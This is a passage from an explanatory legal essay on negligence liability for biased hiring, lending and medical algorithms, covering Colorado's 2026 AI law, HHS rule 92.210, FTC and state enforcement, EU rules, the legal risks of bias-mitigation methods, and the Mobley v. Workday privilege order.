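| | 2024 Act (repealed) | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risks a developer must disclose to deployers | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
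| Deployer's checks for discrimination | At least once a year | None required |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None required |
| Records | Deployers keep impact assessments for at least three years after last use | Both companies keep proof of compliance for at least three years |
| Human review of an adverse decision | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

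The change from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks to "known" ones matters most for a developer that has never tested its model. The 2024 Act would have required the developer to warn deployers about any bias it should have expected, but under the new law it can truthfully report that it knows of none. Negligence law would still treat the developer as knowing what a reasonable test would have revealed.

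The records companies must keep are also of limited use for proving bias. A developer must keep version numbers, logs of changes and the notices it sent to deployers. These could show which version of a screener rejected an applicant, but the law does not require anyone to calculate selection or error rates by group.

The human-review provision is more demanding. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". That last condition addresses recruiters' tendency to copy a biased recommendation. But the review happens only when a rejected person asks for it, so it corrects individual decisions and leaves the model unchanged. An employer can also refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable, a phrase the law does not define.

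The new law deals with carelessness most directly in its rules on lawsuits. When someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over a decision that an automated tool materially influenced, the court must divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their "relative fault". Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $60,000 in a case where the developer never compared its screening tool's results between age groups and the employer ignored a sharp fall in the number of older people reaching interviews. If the court assigned three-quarters of the fault to the developer, the developer's share would be $45,000 and the employer's $15,000.

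The applicant might win such a case on disparate impact without proving that anyone was careless. But to divide the fault, the court would probably have to compare what each company knew, what it could have tested and how easily it could have corrected the bias. So the court could end up assessing reasonable care even though the legislature has removed the duty.

The law is less clear about whether it makes developers liable at all. It states that a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination suit, but also that it creates no new private right of action. A developer could argue that the provision only divides liability that already exists under another statute. The applicant could reply that the legislature would hardly have written detailed rules for developers' liability if developers could never be liable.

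A developer is liable under these provisions only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The law also exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or sets it up for important decisions and its usage policy prohibits using it for them. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore has a strong reason to forbid its use for hiring in the terms, although the ban would help the developer less in a negligence case.

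Companies can't use a contract to change how fault is divided between them. A clause that makes one company pay for the other's discriminatory acts is void, though both can buy insurance. Before this rule, a vendor with more bargaining power could have required every employer to cover its losses, which would have left the vendor little financial reason to test for bias.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the legislature removed the duty of care and the impact assessments, and that people cannot sue companies for violating their rights. The last point is true of the rights the new law creates, such as notice and human review, which only the attorney general can enforce. But the law preserves older claims, including those under the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, and complying with the new law is no defence to them.

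The law is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, a date that Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in late November in *A view from DC*. Enforcement may start later because a court order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), stops the attorney general from enforcing either law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

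The attorney general has also promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that this promise is not binding and leaves companies guessing what counts as egregious.

### "Reasonable efforts" in health care

Colorado's new law exempts most hospitals from its notice and record-keeping rules, except when they hire staff. Hospitals that receive federal money already have a duty under a federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programmes.

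HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart. A hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must then make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each of these tools. Both duties have applied since May 2025.

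One of HHS's examples is an equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. An older version adjusted the result for race, so a Black patient needed more advanced kidney failure than other patients to qualify for the same care. A hospital could comply by switching to a newer version without the adjustment. HHS expects the use of race to attract more scrutiny than the use of age, which often has a sound medical purpose. A hospital whose tool uses age may only need to show that good clinical evidence supports that use.

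HHS named four factors it might consider when judging a hospital's efforts to identify such tools. The first is the hospital's size and resources, since HHS expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small clinic. The second is whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended or adapted it. The third is whether the developer had warned of possible discrimination, and the fourth is whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools, such as reading medical journals or analysing complaints.

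Ordinary negligence law generally makes no allowance for limited resources. The first factor is still easier to justify for a small clinic than for a small developer, because the clinic treats few patients and cannot retrain a model it rents.

The duty would not require a hospital to identify a tool that predicts a patient's needs only from past medical spending, because the tool has no input that measures race. Yet spending was the measure that led the health-care algorithm in Obermeyer and colleagues' study to underestimate how ill Black patients were. HHS chose not to make hospitals find every indirect measure of race because there are so many. It warned them to be careful with tools known to use such measures, and the regulation's general ban on discrimination still applies. A hospital that knows or should know that a tool could discriminate should also consult public sources or ask the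 developer about it.

HHS took a broad view of what a hospital should know, pointing to peer-reviewed studies, professional associations, news reports and its own publications. Several studies had found, for example, that pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure blood oxygen, overestimated oxygen levels more often in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. In one study, these errors delayed doctors' recognition that Black patients needed treatment for COVID-19. A hospital unaware of this research could still have failed to make reasonable efforts.

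Some commenters asked HHS to hold developers strictly liable, and others wanted protection for hospitals that used a tool as its developer intended. HHS rejected strict liability and made each organisation responsible for its own compliance, whatever the developer had done. It also declined to prescribe specific fixes and accepted that no one can always eliminate the risk of bias.

The regulation is still in force, but HHS has weakened related rules. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, and 92.210 is not among them. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS has since removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Section 1557's ban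 on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so HHS may now be less willing to treat an unintended disparity as discrimination under 92.210.

Hospitals may also find it harder to learn about their tools. HHS had expected hospitals to rely partly on a separate rule that requires developers of certified health software to disclose how their tools work. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that HHS has proposed removing that requirement. If developers stop disclosing this information, either hospitals will have to investigate more themselves or courts will have to accept a less thorough effort.

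### Omitted precautions

Regulators have also described reasonable care by listing what a company failed to do. In December 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid of using face recognition without reasonable precautions, in the case that led to its five-year ban. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to:

- consider how false matches could harm customers, and whether the risk was greater for people of some races or for women;
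- test the system's accuracy before using it, or ask its vendors whether they had done so;
- keep poor-quality photographs out of its database of suspects;
- monitor how often the system produced false matches once it was in use;
- train staff properly and warn them that a match could be wrong.

According to the FTC, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single photograph in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Monitoring would have revealed that most of those alerts were wrong, even without a fairness metric.

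The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This comparison of harms and benefits resembles the Hand formula. But the FTC does not have to prove each customer's damages, and it can act on humiliation or a wrongful search that might bring a customer little money in an individual negligence suit.

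The case is only moderate evidence of what the law requires. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and settled, so no court decided whether all five precautions were necessary. Even so, the complaint gave other companies notice of what the FTC expected, much as the agency's earlier data-security cases did in *Wyndham*. Most of these precautions would also apply to a hiring tool.

Massachusetts made a similar case against Earnest, a student-loan company, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending model for disparate impact. The model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

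The college's default rate may help a lender predict whether a borrower will repay, but it also penalises reliable borrowers for the records of other people who went there. A test could have shown how much accuracy the model would lose without the rate. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair lending, assess their risks and report to the attorney general. As with Rite Aid, there was no trial, and the settlement does not establish how much disparity a lender may leave in place.

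Under California's employment regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, has been relevant since October 2025 to a claim that an automated system discriminated and to the employer's defence. A court can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results, and how the employer responded to them.

California's rules do not require a test. They also avoid a weakness of Colorado's presumption, which depended on whether a company had completed the required steps. Suppose two employers each tested a screening tool in 2024 and found that it selected too few women. The first corrected the tool and retested it after every update, while the second filed the report and did nothing. Under California's rules, the second employer's test would probably hurt its case.

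The rules also define an employer's "agent" to include a business that carries out a traditional employer function such as screening applicants. This definition supports the theory in *Mobley v. Workday*, although many of the rejections in that case came before the rules took effect.

California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, give companies another reason to test. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a company must generally let people opt out of a fully automated hiring decision or appeal to a human. It is exempt if the tool only assesses ability to do the job and "works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating". An employer that relies on this exception without testing its tool takes a risk, because it cannot know whether the exception applies.

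### European rules

European lawmakers have put the duty to prevent bias in one law and the rules on compensation in others. The table shows the status of each law in early December 2026.

| Law | Relevant rule | Status | Help for a rejected job applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and take measures to reduce it | High-risk duties postponed to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices | Indirect, through regulators |
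| AI Liability Directive | Courts could have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | None |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software, pay without proof of fault | For products marketed after December 9, 2026 | None for lost pay or discrimination alone |

Article 10 of the AI Act is more specific than a duty of reasonable care. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate" measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used. These requirements resemble Pasquale's proposed duties on training data. A regulator or court must still decide what is appropriate, and the Act sets no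 maximum difference between groups.

An applicant who proves that a developer neglected its data must still show that the neglect caused her rejection, a problem the AI Act does not address. The withdrawn directive would have let courts presume that connection in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence. Without it, she depends on national rules of proof.

The new Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data. Its preamble expressly excludes liability for discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. If a biased tool missed a patient's cancer, the patient could therefore claim under the directive, but a rejected job applicant would need a discrimination claim or national tort law. American negligence law has similar limits, although a patient claiming under the directive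 would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

### Breaking or obeying a statute

American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as proof of breach, a rule called negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit and killed a man who was driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. The state's highest court held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself if he had no excuse, so the jury could not decide that a reasonable person might have done the same. The jury still had to consider whether the missing lights had contributed to the crash.

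The rule applies only if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm and to protect that kind of person. In the English case of *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm swept the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost the case because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading.

The same problem would arise under Colorado's new law. Suppose an employer never tells applicants that it uses a screener, and the screener rejects a qualified woman because of her sex. The employer has broken the notice requirement, but a notice would not have made the screener fair. The violation would be better evidence if the screener had used a false criminal record that she could have corrected if notified. Even then, the employer could argue that the legislature let only the attorney general enforce the law.

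Negligence per se is also of little use when a statute only requires reasonable behaviour. A jury deciding whether a hospital made the "reasonable efforts" required by 92.210 would face nearly the same questions as in an ordinary negligence case. The regulation would still help a patient by showing that the federal government had identified the danger, and HHS's four factors would give the jury something more concrete to consider.

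A statute does not necessarily create a duty where negligence law has none. In *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), parents sued people who had allegedly seen child abuse at a day-care centre and not reported it, although a Texas statute required them to. The Texas Supreme Court refused to apply negligence per se, partly because the defendants had no common-law duty to report the abuse. A rejected applicant could face the same objection, because the economic loss rule limits the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss.

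States also differ in how much weight they give a violation of law as proof of negligence. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut with an excuse. New York treats breaking a state statute as negligence in itself but breaking a city ordinance as only some evidence of negligence. An employer that skipped the audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 would therefore not automatically be negligent.

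Under the Third Restatement, complying with a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that the defendant should have done more. Legislatures normally set minimum requirements and cannot anticipate every danger. An employer that published its New York audit could still be careless if it ignored a large disparity the audit revealed.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the most rigorous form of federal approval for medical devices blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. Most AI diagnostic tools reach the market through less demanding procedures, which generally do not block such claims. A patient's lawyer would therefore need to check how regulators cleared the tool before arguing about its bias.

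### Using a repealed duty as evidence

Colorado's legislature repealed the duty of reasonable care in its 2024 Act before the duty took effect, so no company can have violated it and plaintiffs cannot base a negligence per se claim on it. The Act could still be useful as evidence, especially against a developer that sold hiring or lending tools in Colorado and was preparing to comply.

The repealed state law is strongest as evidence that the risk of discrimination was foreseeable. From May 2024, a developer of the tools it covered could hardly have argued that nobody expected them to discriminate, because a legislature had passed a law about that risk. The repeal did not make the risk less foreseeable.

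The Act is weaker evidence that particular precautions were reasonable. A defendant would point out that the legislature tried to require annual assessments and then decided against it. The plaintiff could answer that the legislature might have had several reasons, including the lawsuit and the cost of paperwork, and that it deliberately left other legal claims in place. The legislature's choice not to make every company assess its tools each year does not show that testing a particular screener would have cost too much.

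A company's own preparations would be more persuasive than either argument. Suppose a vendor planned a $40,000 bias test of its screener to comply with the 2024 Act, then cancelled it the week after the repeal. Its records would show that it knew about the risk and had a suitable test it could afford. The vendor would need a better reason for cancelling than the repeal, such as having already answered the question with an earlier test. Alston & Bird expect that companies "may well continue" assessing their AI systems without a legal requirement. If many do, a vendor that stopped would also fall behind industry custom.

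## Can reducing bias itself break the law?

A developer cannot compare a screener's selection rates for men and women without knowing applicants' sex, and it usually needs the same information to correct a gap. But disparate-treatment law forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, and it protects white people and men too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that majority-group members face no extra requirements when they sue under Title VII. If a correction goes too far, rejected white or male applicants may have a claim.

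Fear of such claims already discourages testing. Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* describes a stalemate in which the public wants companies to address bias, but companies worry that measuring it will increase their liability. Xiang also criticises a 2019 proposal by the federal housing department to shield housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected traits nor close substitutes for them. The department dropped the proposal from its final rule. Removing protected traits and their substitutes does little to make a model fair. For example, the health-care tool that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race.

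The conflict between reducing bias and complying with federal law is greatest for race and sex. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. Federal disability law likewise does not allow people to claim discrimination for not being disabled. A developer correcting a bias against older or disabled applicants therefore faces much less risk under federal law.

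### *Ricci* and the Harvard ruling

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams at the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%). All ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, so 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

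The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city had little evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

The Court also distinguished throwing out results from designing a test. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The distinction matters if a developer discovers a bias after its screener has chosen 2,000 people for interviews. Cancelling some of those interviews to change the racial balance would resemble what New Haven did, while correcting the screener for future applicants is closer to designing a new test. The employer could also keep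 all the scheduled interviews and add more for the people the screener wrongly rejected.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It reasoned that places are limited, so favoring some applicants because of their race disadvantages others. The decision rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and on Title VI, not on employment law. The universities also considered each applicant's race when deciding whom to admit, whereas most methods of correcting a model do not consider each person's race when making decisions.

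### Six methods in order of risk

Courts have hardly begun to consider these methods, so the ratings below are estimates based on *Ricci* and Title VII. They apply to hiring.

| Method | Does the finished model use an applicant's group? | Main objection | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with group labels | No | The company is paying attention to race | Very low |
| Removing proxies | No | The motive may be racial balance | Low |
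| Rebalancing data | No | Training records may count differently by group | Low to moderate |
| Choosing among equally accurate models | No | The choice depends on group results | Low to moderate |
| Training with a fairness constraint | Usually not | The model may give up accuracy for balance | Moderate to high |
| Different cut-offs by group | Yes | The 1991 Civil Rights Act forbids it | Very high |

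To test a model with group labels, a developer runs it without the labels, then uses them to sort the results. The test doesn't change any applicant's score, so nobody loses a job because of it. The labels can be hard to get. Federal credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so lenders often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

Removing a proxy such as postcode also leaves every applicant subject to the same rules. If postcode is unrelated to job performance, the developer has a good reason to remove it that does not depend on race. The developer's legal position is weaker if postcode improved the predictions, perhaps because people who live nearby stay longer, and the developer removed it only to raise one group's selection rate. Karvonen and Marks's technique of neutralising a language model's internal signals for race and sex carries a similarly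 low risk, because it removes the influence of those traits on the model's output instead of compensating for them.

Rebalancing can mean collecting more examples of people underrepresented in the data, such as dark-skinned patients. This is easy to defend because it makes the model more accurate for them. A developer can also change how much existing records count. Suppose 40 of a company's 80 group A employees have high ratings, but only 5 of its 20 group B employees do. To remove the link between group and rating, a common formula counts each highly rated group B employee as 1.8 people and each highly rated group A employee as 0.9. The records describe past employees, so reweighting them does not directly decide anyone's application. But a rejected group A applicant's lawyer could still show a jury the two weights as evidence that the company treated the groups differently.

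A developer can instead train several models without group labels and, among those that are equally accurate, release the one with the smallest disparity. The developer makes this choice before anyone applies, so no applicant loses a result she has earned. That distinction answers an opponent who could object that the developer, like New Haven, chose a test because of who passed it. An employer can also lose a disparate-impact case for refusing an equally good practice with a smaller disparity, so Congress is very unlikely to have meant to make adopting that practice illegal.

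A fairness constraint makes the gap between groups part of what the model learns to reduce. In one version, training minimises

**prediction error + λ × gap between groups**

where a larger λ means that the developer will accept more errors to close the gap. The finished model need not know an applicant's group, but it may learn to guess. In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton and colleagues used an invented hiring dataset to show that such a model could start rewarding long hair because more women have it. Long-haired men would benefit and short-haired women would lose out. A constraint on error rates is easier to defend than one on selection rates, because its aim is to judge qualified people equally well.

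Using a lower cut-off for group B would be the simplest way to raise its selection rate, but in hiring it is almost certainly illegal. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which test-takers were ranked only against others of their own race. Medicine is more flexible, at least about sex, and doctors routinely use a lower haemoglobin cut-off to diagnose anaemia in women than in men because healthy levels differ.

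### How scholars read the rulings

The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that considering race while building a model is not always disparate treatment. Many corrections remove an unfair disadvantage without giving anyone a preference, so the developer does not need to defend them as affirmative action. She reads *Ricci* as mainly protecting people who have already taken a test and relied on its rules, which fits the Court's distinction between designing a test and discarding its results.

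Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that the law may allow a model to use race to decide which other facts are informative. Suppose gaps in employment predict poor performance for one racial group but not for another. A model given each applicant's race could count the gaps only for the group where they predict performance, and would make fewer mistakes. But two applicants with identical résumés could then receive different scores because of their race, which is ordinarily disparate treatment. In hiring, the 1991 ban on adjusting test results makes Hellman's approach even riskier.

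Xiang's solution relies on causation, which fits the law's ban on decisions made "because of" a protected trait. Xiang would allow a developer to use data on race to remove the effect that race has already had. If managers' prejudice lowered Black employees' ratings, for example, the developer could estimate by how much and correct the ratings before training. But Xiang acknowledges that separating causes from correlations is hard, and a developer that overestimated the effect of prejudice would give Black applicants a preference.

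Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) more readily treats race-aware design as affirmative action, and argues that the law can allow it. That defence depends partly on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let a private employer reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. The Court has not overruled *Weber*, but the Harvard decision makes it much riskier to rely on.

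The Office of Legal Counsel takes the strictest view, arguing in a June 2026 opinion that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On this view, a developer that removed postcode to help Black applicants could be discriminating against everyone else. The Office relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about voting districts, and partly on a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito. Alito dissented when the Court declined to review a federal appeals court decision upholding a Virginia high school's admissions policy, which reserved places for top students from each middle school. His dissent is therefore weak authority for treating every race-neutral correction as discrimination.

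The Office's position is also difficult to apply when a developer has two equally accurate models. The Office still treats an employer's refusal to use an equally effective alternative with smaller disparities as evidence of discrimination. But under the Office's reasoning, an employer that adopted the alternative because of its smaller racial effect could also be discriminating, unless it could give another reason for preferring that model.

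### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by Crowell & Moring). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory, and that the June opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

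The opinion would make these cases much harder for plaintiffs to win. A plaintiff would have to prove that her alternative was just as effective as the employer's practice, taking cost into account, and she would lose if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. A lender in Upstart's position could therefore win just by showing a genuine disagreement about accuracy. In the screener example, negligence law would compare the $150,000 cost of the fix with the $1.2 million of harm it would spare applicants, but under the opinion an employer might be able to refuse the fix because it cost more than doing nothing.

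But the Office does not say that testing for disparities is illegal, and it accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination. It also expressly declines to address age discrimination law, so the opinion does not affect the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FTC to explain how federal law might override state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". In a proposed statement published in July, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's 2024 Act appeared to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides such an act where the two conflict. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the Act did not expressly require ideological bias, only protection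 against discrimination.

Under the FTC's proposed policy, a company may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers a model towards goals they do not expect. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that this could apply even if the goal is to comply with discrimination law. A developer can reduce the risk by telling customers what it has corrected and why. The FTC's theory also fits some corrections poorly. For example, correcting a screening model that underrates qualified women makes its output more truthful.

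| Federal document | Whom it binds | Consequence for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14281, April 2025 | Federal agencies | Fewer federal disparate-impact cases |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Federal agencies | Federal support for challenges to state AI laws |
| Office of Legal Counsel opinion, June 2026 | The EEOC, which requested it | New arguments for defendants, which courts may reject |
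| FTC's proposed statement, July 2026 | Nobody, as a proposal | Warning of how the FTC might treat undisclosed steering |

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims continue, and Kim and Eisler add that a later administration can overrule the June opinion. In response to the opinion, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) advise employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions, while Reed Smith warns in *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact* that employers who abandon defensible hiring practices may face other claims.

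The EEOC has continued to retreat. In July 2026 it moved to stop collecting the yearly workforce demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers have had to submit, a 60-year-old requirement (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, which leaves employers with less federal guidance to follow (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

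### xAI's challenge to Colorado's law

xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026 to block the state's 2024 AI Act. The company argues, among other constitutional claims, that the Act would compel speech by dictating what its model may say. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

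The speech argument is stronger for a chatbot's answer to a political question than for a hiring score. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A score that decides who gets an interview is also closer to conduct than to opinion.

Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Justice Department makes two equal-protection arguments against the Colorado AI Act. The first is that the Act would compel developers to discriminate. But a developer could have done much of what the Act's duty of reasonable care required by testing its model and removing useless proxies. The argument is more likely to succeed if a court accepts the Office of Legal Counsel's view that even those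 steps can be discrimination. The second argument is that the Act allowed developers to discriminate to promote diversity. This objection is stronger, because the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines on April 27. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the Act or its replacement. Mills reported that the attorney general would hold a hearing on proposed rules on October 26. The legislature has removed the duty that xAI and the Justice Department attacked, so they will need to find a provision in the new law that compels speech or discrimination. Its requirements for notices, records and human review are less obvious targets.

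### Legal risk as part of the burden

The burden B includes the risk that a fix leads to a lawsuit. Suppose the screener's developer estimates a 5% chance that a fix will lead to a discrimination suit costing $2 million. That risk adds $100,000 to the expected cost of the fix.

| Fix | Cost without legal risk | Cost with legal risk | Harm prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove proxy features | $150,000 | $250,000 | $1.2 million | Yes |
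| Retrain the model | $400,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | No longer |

Retraining was already a close decision, so the legal risk is enough to excuse the developer from it. Removing the proxy features is one of the least risky fixes, and the legal risk would have to exceed $1.05 million to excuse leaving them in. The developer should also check whether it could retrain in a safer way. If better labels would achieve as much as a fairness constraint, the developer cannot cite the constraint's legal risk as a reason to do neither.

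Negligence law should not require a precaution that another law forbids, so a plaintiff cannot argue that the developer of a hiring tool should have used different cut-offs by race. When it is unclear whether a precaution is legal, a court should judge the legal risk as it appeared at the time. A developer that hesitated in July 2026, a month after the Office of Legal Counsel published its opinion, had better reason for caution than one that had ignored the same bias since 2023.

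Even a cautious developer would struggle to justify doing nothing. Testing doesn't change any applicant's result, and the developer can warn employers about a disparity without altering the model. If it believes every effective correction is illegal, it can still stop selling the tool for that use. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court told New Haven that "fear of litigation alone" could not justify its race-based decision. A court could be equally sceptical of a developer whose only reason for ignoring errors that harm Black applicants is that white applicants might sue.

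Legal risk is a better excuse for leaving a disparity in place when the disparity does not come from error. Of the two résumé screeners compared earlier, Screener 1 makes more errors on group B, so its developer can narrow the gap in error rates by judging applicants more accurately. Screener 2 has equal error rates and selects fewer people from group B only because fewer of them are qualified. If those qualifications were measured fairly, equalising the selection rates would mean passing over better-qualified applicants because of their group, and the developer would have a strong legal reason to refuse.

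## How would each side prove its case?

A plaintiff has to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness harmed her. Figures covering thousands of applicants can be strong evidence of carelessness, but they rarely establish that a particular applicant would have gotten an interview if the model had been fairer.

Most of the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's own files. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The same document can often help either side.

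| Document | What it could show for the plaintiff | What it could show for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Nobody planned to compare older and younger applicants | It chose sensible groups and sample sizes before seeing any results |
| Test results | It knew about the disparity at release | A reasonable test found no disparity |
| Rejected versions of the model | A fairer version worked equally well | The fairer versions made many more mistakes |
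| Reasons for stopping | It stopped testing to meet a launch date | The next fix would have cost more than the harm it prevented |
| Complaints and replies | Customers had already reported the problem | It investigated quickly and corrected the model |

The date of each document matters. A memo explaining why the developer stopped is far more persuasive if an engineer wrote it the week before release than if a lawyer wrote it after the first complaint.

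Missing records can also count against a company. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that if they fail to keep data on a tool's effects, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer that those effects were adverse. The EEOC plans to rescind one source of that inference, the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Federal courts can separately tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

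### The *Mobley* privilege order

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case against a vendor of hiring software, asked for the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold all three under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

Her decision depended on how Workday had organised the work. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood), Workday told the court that its lawyers had curated the data, that the tests were for legal advice, not business use, and that it had never given the data to a regulator. Workday also limited access to people who needed the material to give legal advice. One of its in-house lawyers supported this account with a detailed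 declaration.

The plaintiffs relied on *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers communications but not the facts behind them. They argued that code written by data scientists is engineering work, whoever supervises it. Judge Beeler thought *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004), a federal case in Georgia, was a closer precedent. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that *Suboh* left raw data unprotected but protected a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it, because those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

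This reasoning is stronger for the choice of data than for the results. A lawyer's decision to compare applicants over and under fifty reveals a legal theory, but the resulting selection rates mostly show how the software behaves. Another judge might order a company to disclose the rates but not the lawyers' reasons for calculating them.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler replied that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough. Workday had not argued in court that the tests proved its tools were unbiased.

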